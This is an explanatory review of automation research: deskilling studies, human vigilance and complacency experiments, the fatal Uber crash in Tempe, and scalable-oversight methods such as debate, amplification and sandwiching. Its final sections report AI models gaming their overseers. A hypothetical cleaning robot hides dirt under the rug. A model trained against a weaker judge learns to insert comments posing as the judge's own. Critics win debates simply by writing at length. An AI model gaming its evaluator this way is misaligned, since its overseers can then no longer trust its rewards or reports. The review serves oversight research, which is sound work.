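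Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres were in a trial where the date determined whether the AI was on, so doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

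The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The main objection is that the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could be the cause. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried, and the study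 had no data on how long they spent looking.

The results with the AI switched on add to this doubt. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors' unaided performance had dropped enough to make the AI look useful by comparison, and that the same may have happened in earlier AI trials. But detection would also have fallen, both with and without AI, if the second group of patients simply had fewer adenomas.

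Skill decay also seems an unlikely explanation for the drop. These doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and still did almost half of their colonoscopies in the second period without AI, so it would be surprising if their skill had faded in three months. A change in effort is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when they had AI help. If reduced effort explains the drop, the doctors may still be able to search as carefully as before.

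Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter, prefer to call the effect "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort on spotting them and more on other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals do not preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

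In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials. Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study a reassuring signal for AI-assisted colonoscopy.

### Skills that people never learn

Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result on hand-flying depends on pilots having once mastered the skill, and may no longer hold if airlines cut back on teaching it. Bainbridge had the same worry about the next generation of operators. The Polish study could not test this, because all 19 doctors had learned to find adenomas long before the AI arrived. In another of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov were more concerned about trainees, who might learn to look for the AI's marks instead of growths.

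Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this kind of learning directly. Tamkin works at the AI company Anthropic, where Shen did the research on a fellowship. They recruited 52 regular Python programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran. All had instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

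The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17 per cent difference, although 4.15 is about 15 per cent of 27. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second.

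The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing mistakes in code). Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more mistakes to fix. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Because the assistant wrote correct code, its users missed the debugging practice they would need to catch its mistakes.

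Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts, and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
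| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who had the AI fix their code learned the least and were also the slowest. Those who asked it only about concepts scored far higher than those who handed it the whole task, and took only slightly longer. But the groups were very small, and participants chose how to use the AI. Better or more curious programmers may have been more likely to ask about concepts. If so, telling everyone to do that would raise scores by less than the differences in the table.

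Random assignment makes the overall comparison more convincing than the one from Poland, because the two groups should have differed only in whether they had the assistant. That difference was hard to enforce. In an early trial run, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and the researchers eventually moved to a platform where they could record screens.

The experiment lasted only about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. Someone who learns less about Trio in an afternoon might catch up after a month of using it at work. The participants also had no particular reason to learn it, since they earned a flat $150 and were told to finish as fast as they could. On the other hand, the assistant was a chat window running GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with AI agents, which write and run code with much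 less human involvement, but they did not test one.

Some researchers already make much broader claims. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) argues that the deskilling Bainbridge described applies equally to people who work with AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the foundations they need to supervise it. The latter paper is a review and argument rather than an experiment.

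The pilots, doctors and programmers in these studies all had to do a task without the machine that usually helped them. Someone who oversees AI needs a somewhat different skill, that of judging whether the machine's finished work is right. None of these researchers measured how that skill changes over months or years of supervising AI. The debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz come closest to testing it, and the AI users fell furthest behind on those questions.

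## Why do people monitor reliable machines badly?

An operator's skill helps only if they notice that the machine has failed. Human factors researchers explain missed failures in three main ways: attention fades during a long watch, people check a machine less once they are used to it, and people who only watch a process lose track of what it is doing. Each explanation has a classic experiment behind it, but researchers still disagree about whether the results apply to experienced staff in real control rooms and how much of the problem is operator error.

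### Long watches and rare signals

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, searching radar screens for blips that revealed German U-boats. According to the US National Research Council's *Workload Transition*, the observers were well trained and clearly motivated, but they missed more and more blips as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth, whose work Bainbridge later cited, to study the problem.

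Mackworth devised a simple imitation of the job, called the clock test. A pointer moved around a blank dial in small jumps, one per second, and the watcher had to press a key whenever it made a jump of double length. Double jumps came 12 times every half hour, at irregular intervals, and the session lasted two hours. Watchers missed about 15 per cent of them in the first half hour and 26 to 28 per cent in each later half hour. This fall in the detection of rare signals during a session is called the vigilance decrement.

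Most of the decline came within the first hour, and after two hours the watchers were still catching more than 70% of the double jumps. That is a smaller decline than one might expect from Bainbridge's claim that monitoring for unlikely faults is humanly impossible.

However, real faults can be much rarer than double jumps, which made up one in 150 of the pointer's movements. Grier and colleagues (2003) say that signals usually make up 2 to 5 per cent of events in laboratory tests, and may be rarer in real work. An operator whose system fails once every 10,000 hours is far outside that range. Nobody can run an experiment long enough to measure vigilance at that rate, so applying Mackworth's numbers to that operator is guesswork.

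A detection rate can fall for two reasons. Watchers may get worse at telling a double jump from a single one, or they may see just as well but want to be more certain before they press the key. Extra caution is often sensible when signals are rare. Suppose a watcher responds to 90 per cent of double jumps and, by mistake, to 2 per cent of ordinary ones. If one jump in 150 is double, the watcher will average 0.9 correct responses and about 3 false alarms over 150 jumps, so fewer than one response in four is correct. A watcher who realises this will become more cautious and miss more real signals. Researchers can tell the two causes apart by also counting false alarms, which fall only if watchers have become more cautious.

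Grier and colleagues argue that monitoring takes sustained effort, and that people get worse at detecting problems because they cannot keep up the effort, not because their minds go blank. Psychologists traditionally thought of monitoring as tedious but undemanding. If Grier and colleagues are right, an operator who seems idle may be working hard, and a manager who treats monitoring as a rest from other duties is mistaken.

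### Checking a familiar machine less

Mackworth's watchers had nothing else to do, but most operators have several tasks at once and must decide where to look. They are complacent if they check an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance.

The participants used a simple flight simulator on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They kept a marker on target with a joystick and managed the fuel tanks by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the system missed one, the participant was supposed to notice and correct it. For some participants, the system caught either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions throughout the experiment. For the others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes.

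People whose system kept switching between good and poor reliability noticed about 80 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, but people whose system stayed the same noticed only about a third. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. It arose because a steady system let people settle into a view of how much attention it needed. The number of failures cannot explain the gap, because the steadily good and steadily poor systems together missed as many malfunctions as the switching ones did.

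In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch. They detected the malfunctions that the automation missed very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or varied. Complacency therefore seems to require other tasks that compete for attention. People who only monitor a machine may still tire, but this experiment gives little reason to expect them to become complacent.

Even the more reliable system that Parasuraman and colleagues tested missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, which would be unacceptable in an airliner. They showed that people can neglect a machine that fails often, but left open what happens over years with a machine that almost never fails.

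### Watching without understanding

The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of noticing a failure and taking over after a period of passive monitoring. The usual explanation is a loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness means knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what will happen next, and someone can look at every display without having it.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that works out decisions from stored rules. They compared five arrangements: the person made every decision without help, the expert system gave advice, it acted if the person agreed, it acted unless the person objected, or it decided alone. The expert system then failed, and people had to make the decisions themselves.

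After the automation failed, people who had relied on it fully took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand, and they had lower situation awareness. They had taken in the basic information about as well as everyone else but understood less well what it meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Someone who only watches can see the same information without having to weigh it to make a choice.

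This problem differs from skill decay, since these people had been passive for minutes rather than months. It is also hard to fix by telling people to look more carefully, because they had already seen what they needed to see. The cause is less certain than the effect, though. People who make no decisions have less reason to care about the answer, which could produce the same pattern.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

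If these mechanisms matter, people should cope worse with a breakdown the more the machine had been doing. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked each experiment's conditions by automation and by outcome, then measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of +1 means the outcome rose with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

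| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The benefit of more automation while it works is well supported, but there is weaker evidence that it harms performance when automation fails. In five of the nine experiments, people did worse after a breakdown when they had had more automation. Three experiments showed practically no relationship, and in one people did slightly better. Situation awareness fell in only five of the 11 experiments that measured it. Because the method uses ranks, designers can't use it to estimate how much worse people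 became.

Onnasch and colleagues found the most trouble when a machine went from helping people analyse a situation to choosing what to do about it. Among the six experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This fits well with Endsley and Kiris's explanation, since people who still have to choose must keep thinking. But only two of the six had measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from members of Onnasch's team. The conclusion is plausible, but two experiments are too few to justify a figure as precise as −0.90.

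### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, who studies nuclear control rooms in Norway, think this makes the results a poor guide to complex workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they looked separately at the other four experiments. Airline pilots did better with more automation while it worked, military personnel doing a task outside their expertise did worse, and the other two experiments showed no effect. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found that it fell.

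*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) also reports the pair's own experiment with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system using a computer that automated the written procedure to one of four degrees. During the test, one relief valve stuck open. A later disturbance made the open valve dangerous because the plant could cool too quickly and lose coolant, so the crew had to block the stuck valve by closing another one.

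More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the failure or change their workload. Their situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 talk about this and three other simulator studies, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that operators felt more out of the loop when the procedures were more automated, which does fit the prediction.

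In another of the four studies, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers looked for out-of-the-loop episodes by searching the records for signs of lost awareness or poor performance, and experts marked 17 episodes as probable cases. After examining these in detail, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

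The researchers behind the meta-analysis were not persuaded. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where DOA stands for degree of automation, made five objections to the experiment with the stuck valve:

- The valve failed, but the computerised procedure did not. Automation that helps with faults and keeps working could easily make people better at dealing with them.
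- The test of situation awareness asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own reports.
- With only eight crews, the experiment might have missed a real effect.
- Nobody measured routine performance, so the experiment could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

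In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They added data from two more scenarios, giving the analysis a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for, and again found that automation had no effect on response time or performance.

The extra data largely answer the objection about eight crews. The objection about the valve is harder to answer because, although the stuck valve stopped the computer from going on to the next step, the computer never gave the crew a wrong instruction. The experiment is good evidence that trained crews can handle a fault in the plant just as well with highly automated procedures, but it leaves open how they would handle a fault in the procedures themselves.

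By contrast, a study by Qing Tao comparing paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants found that operators' situation awareness fell with more automation, although they performed better and had a lower mental workload. Wickens and colleagues themselves say it is still unsettled whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex workplaces. That seems right, and designers should not use the average of 18 experiments, mostly on students, to predict what will happen in a particular control room.

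### When is it reasonable not to look?

Most of these studies assess monitoring at least partly by what people miss. Onnasch and colleagues counted some missed failures as evidence of poor situation awareness. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this kind of inference in 2000. They write that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance.

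They start from the fact that an operator with many instruments can look at only one at a time. The best strategy is to look often at the instruments that change quickly or go wrong frequently, and seldom at those that hardly ever do. An operator who follows this strategy perfectly will still miss some faults on the instruments they seldom check, so a missed fault does not by itself show that the operator was complacent.

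A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Each check has a cost, because it takes attention away from other work. Checking less often saves on that cost but leaves faults unnoticed for longer, on average for half the time between checks. The total cost is lowest when:

time between checks = √(2 × cost of a check ÷ (faults per second × cost of each second a fault goes unnoticed))

Suppose a check costs 1 unit, an unnoticed fault costs 5 units per second, and a fault occurs once every 1,000 seconds on average. The operator should check every 20 seconds. If engineers make the machine 100 times more reliable, the best interval rises to 200 seconds. Now suppose an experimenter counts a fault as missed unless the operator reacts within 10 seconds. An operator who checks every 20 seconds will catch half the faults, and one who checks the more reliable machine every 200 seconds will catch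 only one in 20, although both check as often as they should.

By the same formula, if an unnoticed fault on the more reliable machine does 100 times as much harm, the best interval between checks falls back to 20 seconds. Machines that seldom fail but can kill people when they do may therefore need frequent checks for as long as they run.

To show that people are complacent, an experimenter has to record how often they check the machine, for example with an eye tracker or with readings that stay hidden until someone clicks on them. The experimenter also needs a standard for how often they should check, which depends on how often the machine fails, how long its faults last, how much harm a missed fault does and what else the person has to do. Participants must be able to learn these things, because otherwise they can't adjust their checking to them. People are complacent if they check less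 often than the standard, regardless of how many faults they miss.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey came close to this in a 2008 experiment with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automatic aid diagnosed faults, and participants had to click to see the readings they could use to check its diagnosis. The researchers could therefore compare the readings people opened with those they needed. But clicks and eye movements only record what a person looked at. Endsley and Kiris's participants had taken in the information without understanding it properly, so a full test would also have to ask people what they thought was happening.

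Parasuraman and colleagues recorded which malfunctions people caught, but had no standard for how often people should have checked for them. People may have neglected the steady systems. Or they may have learned how a steady system behaved and sensibly given more attention to steering and fuel, while they had reason to keep checking a system that kept changing. This second explanation is easier to believe for the more reliable steady system than for the less reliable one, which missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes.

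### The death in Tempe

Carmakers have given the job of monitoring automation to drivers, who have much less training than a nuclear crew. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, but that the overall findings were mixed.

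On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and one employee sat behind the wheel to monitor it and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the crash in a 2019 report.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. When the system recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for one second, which the engineers had programmed it to do because of false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

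That left the operator to prevent the collision, but she was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about what it called "automation complacency". Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each vehicle from two people to one. A camera in each vehicle recorded the operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

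The recording from that night shows where the operator was looking, which many experiments do not measure directly. She was complacent even by Moray and Inagaki's standard. Missing a failure could kill someone, so she could not reasonably justify looking away for seconds at a time to watch a television show. But Uber had left one person to watch a machine that seldom needed help, the kind of job Fitts and colleagues had warned against in 1951. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

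## What is the problem of scalable oversight?

The operator in Tempe would probably have recognised the danger if she had been watching the road. By contrast, someone who rates an AI model's work may look carefully and still not know whether it is right. But when AI safety researchers first defined scalable oversight, they were concerned that people had too little time to check the work, and they only later turned to whether people were able to judge it.

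### A limited budget of careful judgement

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists scalable oversight as one of five research problems, which it illustrates with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot's designers might want it to maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. But no user has time to do that for every attempt the robot makes while it learns, so the designers have to train it on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained only on visible dirt may learn to hide the mess under the rug.

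In this version of the problem, the user's careful judgement determines whether the robot did well. The designers know how to find this out, but lack the resources to do so often enough.

The main solution Amodei and colleagues discussed was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its reward on only a small share of attempts, perhaps one in ten, but is judged on all of them. If it ignored the attempts where the reward was hidden, it would learn very slowly.

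A better system would learn which easy-to-check signals predict the real reward, and when to trust them. The robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" usually agrees with a detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt is also a good predictor and even easier to check. It could then learn from many attempts that nobody had inspected.

Amodei and colleagues thought this might also discourage cheating. If the robot hides dirt under the rug, the user's first impression no longer predicts the result of the occasional inspection, and the robot loses a signal it needs. But this works only if the inspection includes looking under the rug.

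### From too little time to too little ability

Giving the user more hours would solve the robot's problem, but by 2018 some of the same researchers were writing about tasks for which more hours would not be enough. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. It calls some of these tasks "beyond human scale", because one person can neither do them nor take in enough information to judge how well a machine does them. People could judge an economic policy by waiting several years to see how the economy grew, but a system that had to wait that long for feedback would learn very slowly.

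Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. They wanted methods that would keep working after AI reached broadly human-level performance, even if a model was deliberately misleading its supervisors. They cited the 2016 paper, but the robot's user in that paper could judge well and only lacked time. The supervisor in their definition might judge wrongly even with unlimited time. Bainbridge's "impossible task" argument had combined both difficulties.

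Researchers now use the term for both. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the challenge as getting a reliable reward signal when human supervision is scarce, limited or less capable than the system.

### Debate

If people cannot judge an answer unaided, another AI model might help them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models to argue against each other:

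1. Two models receive the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, and the process repeats with new questions.

After training, users need only the answer and can skip the debate.

Suppose a user asks two models where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The user may never have thought about passports, but can judge each point once it is raised. The debate can stay short because it follows a single line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice.

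The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For example, suppose a model states how many prime numbers there are below one million. The judge cannot count them, but can make the model give separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range and check that they add up. If the overall total is wrong, the total for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The model then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge can expose the false claim by checking whether that number is prime.

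Irving and colleagues generalised this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge who has limited time and can only check finished answers can supervise work on problems in the class NP. With the help of two perfect debaters, the same judge can supervise work on problems in PSPACE, the class of all problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. But real models do not debate perfectly, and people are less consistent than the algorithm that acts as the judge in the proof.

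In the 2018 experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them, the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time, even though the liar could pick whichever wrong digit was easiest to defend. The experiment involved no human judge and no language, and neither player could lie about a pixel. It showed that an honest player can beat one who selects evidence misleadingly, which is easier than beating one who invents it.

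The human judge of a debate has to follow the argument to its last step and accept the result. Irving and colleagues worried that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a model might win by defending a popular error. They also noted that many judgements combine several lines of evidence, while a debate follows one, and that some arguments may rely on concepts the judge cannot understand. They thought experiments were needed to find out whether people are good enough judges.

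### Building up from easier tasks

Christiano and colleagues proposed a different method, amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones. To find the largest risks in a hundred-page design, for example, the person might ask separate questions about parts of it. Copies of an AI model answer these, and the person combines the results. At first the model answers at random and the person does all the useful work, but the model then learns to give the combined answer directly. This makes it a better assistant, so the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

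Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial computing tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. But the person's place was taken by a hand-written program with the method for dividing each task built in. The experiment therefore did not test whether people can divide up real problems, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

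Recursive reward modelling uses a similar ladder to help people judge work. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) start with a model trained on people's ratings of a task they can evaluate. That model helps people rate a second model on a harder task, the second helps them rate a third, and so on. To train a model to write fantasy novels, for example, people could use helper models that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. These jobs are easier than writing a novel, and people can rate how well the helpers do them.

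The person has to make sure the helpers cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the novel copies an existing book, training won't discourage copying. Leike and colleagues also left open whether mistakes accumulate from one model to the next. If each step lost 5 per cent of the previous step's accuracy and nothing corrected the loss, about 60 per cent of the original accuracy would remain after ten steps. The person also does a smaller share of the evaluation at each step and relies more on the helpers.

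An AI critic is a simpler kind of helper. One model does the work, a second points out possible faults, and a person decides which are real. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which critics helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, but the critics also reported problems that did not exist. A person who cannot tell a real fault from an invented one may therefore reject good work. In the same literature, larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise, so it is not clear that critics will keep up.

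### Is checking easier than producing?

All these methods rely on some version of the premise that checking or refuting an answer is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues give the example of a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Finding one can take a computer an extremely long time, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it.

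The premise fails for many yes-or-no questions, because checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as answering the question. Leike and colleagues think that asking for an explanation solves this, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to write. This is plausible for a mathematical proof, where every step is on the page, but less so for their example of a research paper. They expect a paper to be easier to review than to write, but a reviewer who does not repeat the experiments may be unable to tell that the data are invented.

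The route is also unusually easy to check, because following it once shows whether it works. Before approving a large computer program, an evaluator has to be confident that it contains no serious fault, and someone who finds none may have missed one. Debate and critics are meant to help by having a capable model look for the fault. Other results, such as the effects of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem, take too long to appear.

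Even where evaluating work is easier than producing it, that may not be enough for oversight to work. The premise is about how hard the two tasks are for the same person, but an evaluator also has to be capable enough to find the model's mistakes. Someone may find it much easier to check proofs than to write them and still miss the mistakes of a far better mathematician.

### Sandwiching

These methods are hard to test because if an AI system outperforms everyone, nobody can reliably mark the results. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues developed into an experimental design. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts assess the results only at the end. For example, people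 with no medical training might try to make a model give sound medical advice without consulting a doctor or a textbook.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with a chatbot from Anthropic. One group of five people answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge. Another five answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words and had five minutes for each question, which was not enough time to read the whole story. Everyone answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then a different 100 without it.

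| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates, no time limit on stories) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

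People with the chatbot scored about ten points higher than the chatbot's best result alone, so they did more than copy its answers. Some asked it to quote the passage that supported its answer, then looked for the quotation in the story. Others asked about each option in a fresh conversation and watched for contradictions.

Average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent on the exam questions and from 38 to 75 per cent on the stories, close to the accuracy people reached with the chatbot in both cases. But they were overconfident in the answers they felt surest about. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right only 81 per cent of the time on the exam questions and 88 per cent on the stories. Some participants accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

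These results come from eight people, because Bowman and colleagues left out the top scorer in each group. Without help, one had got 84 per cent of the exam questions right and the other 89 per cent of the story questions, both well above the model's score. Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, which is a reason to exclude them, but doing so also removed the two people the chatbot was least likely to help and might even have misled.

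Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. A real supervisor of a superhuman system could not do this. It probably had little effect on their scores, because accuracy with the chatbot improved by an average of only 0.7 per cent between the first and second halves. However, the experiment could not show whether people can recognise a reliable method without an answer key. Participants also used a finished model, and nobody trained a model on their answers.

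The chatbot was weak by today's standards, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that researchers could study the problem before superhuman systems existed.

### Can a weak judge train a stronger model?

More recent experiments often replace the human judge with a weaker AI model, which is cheaper and can judge far more answers. Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps such a judge decide if a stronger model's answer is correct. In their version of debate, a critic may agree or disagree with the answer. They compared this with showing the judge only the answer, or the answer and the stronger model's defence of it.

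Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal first reported that debate did better than the author's defence in three of five pairings of models, on code and logic puzzles. Their update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to correct and incorrect answers.

| Task | Stronger model / judge | Answer alone | With author's defence | With debate |
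|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
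| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues compare debate with the author's defence and find improvements in five of the eight rows. But in mathematics, the defence made judges perform worse by persuading them to accept more wrong answers. Compared with showing the judge only the answer, debate clearly helped in just four rows. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than later rounds of argument.

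In the original five pairings, every stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, yet debate helped only three of the judges. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic also had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge had to test the critic's claims. Some judges stopped checking once they had a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts on code, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but only 16 to 31 per cent with one.

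In the update, Elasky and colleagues are less confident that even the successful judges were thinking for themselves, because much of the improvement probably came from judges "rubber stamping" a critic that was usually right. If so, debate lets judges benefit from the critic's ability but gives them little protection against a critic that tries to mislead them. The critics in the study had no incentive to mislead, and no model was trained on the judges' verdicts.

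In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way, using a weaker Gemini model to judge a stronger one's solutions to competition mathematics problems. They used the correct answers only to measure progress. Without debate, the stronger model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to fool the judge, for instance by adding comments that appeared to come from the judge.

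When a critic argued against every solution, the model's accuracy stayed close to its peak. That peak was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without debate and 77.3 per cent when training on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, but the stability could be valuable because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall.

Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, whether or not the solution was correct. They think fooling the judge is the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. But a word limit may keep the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. The experiment covered only mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong, and involved no human judges.

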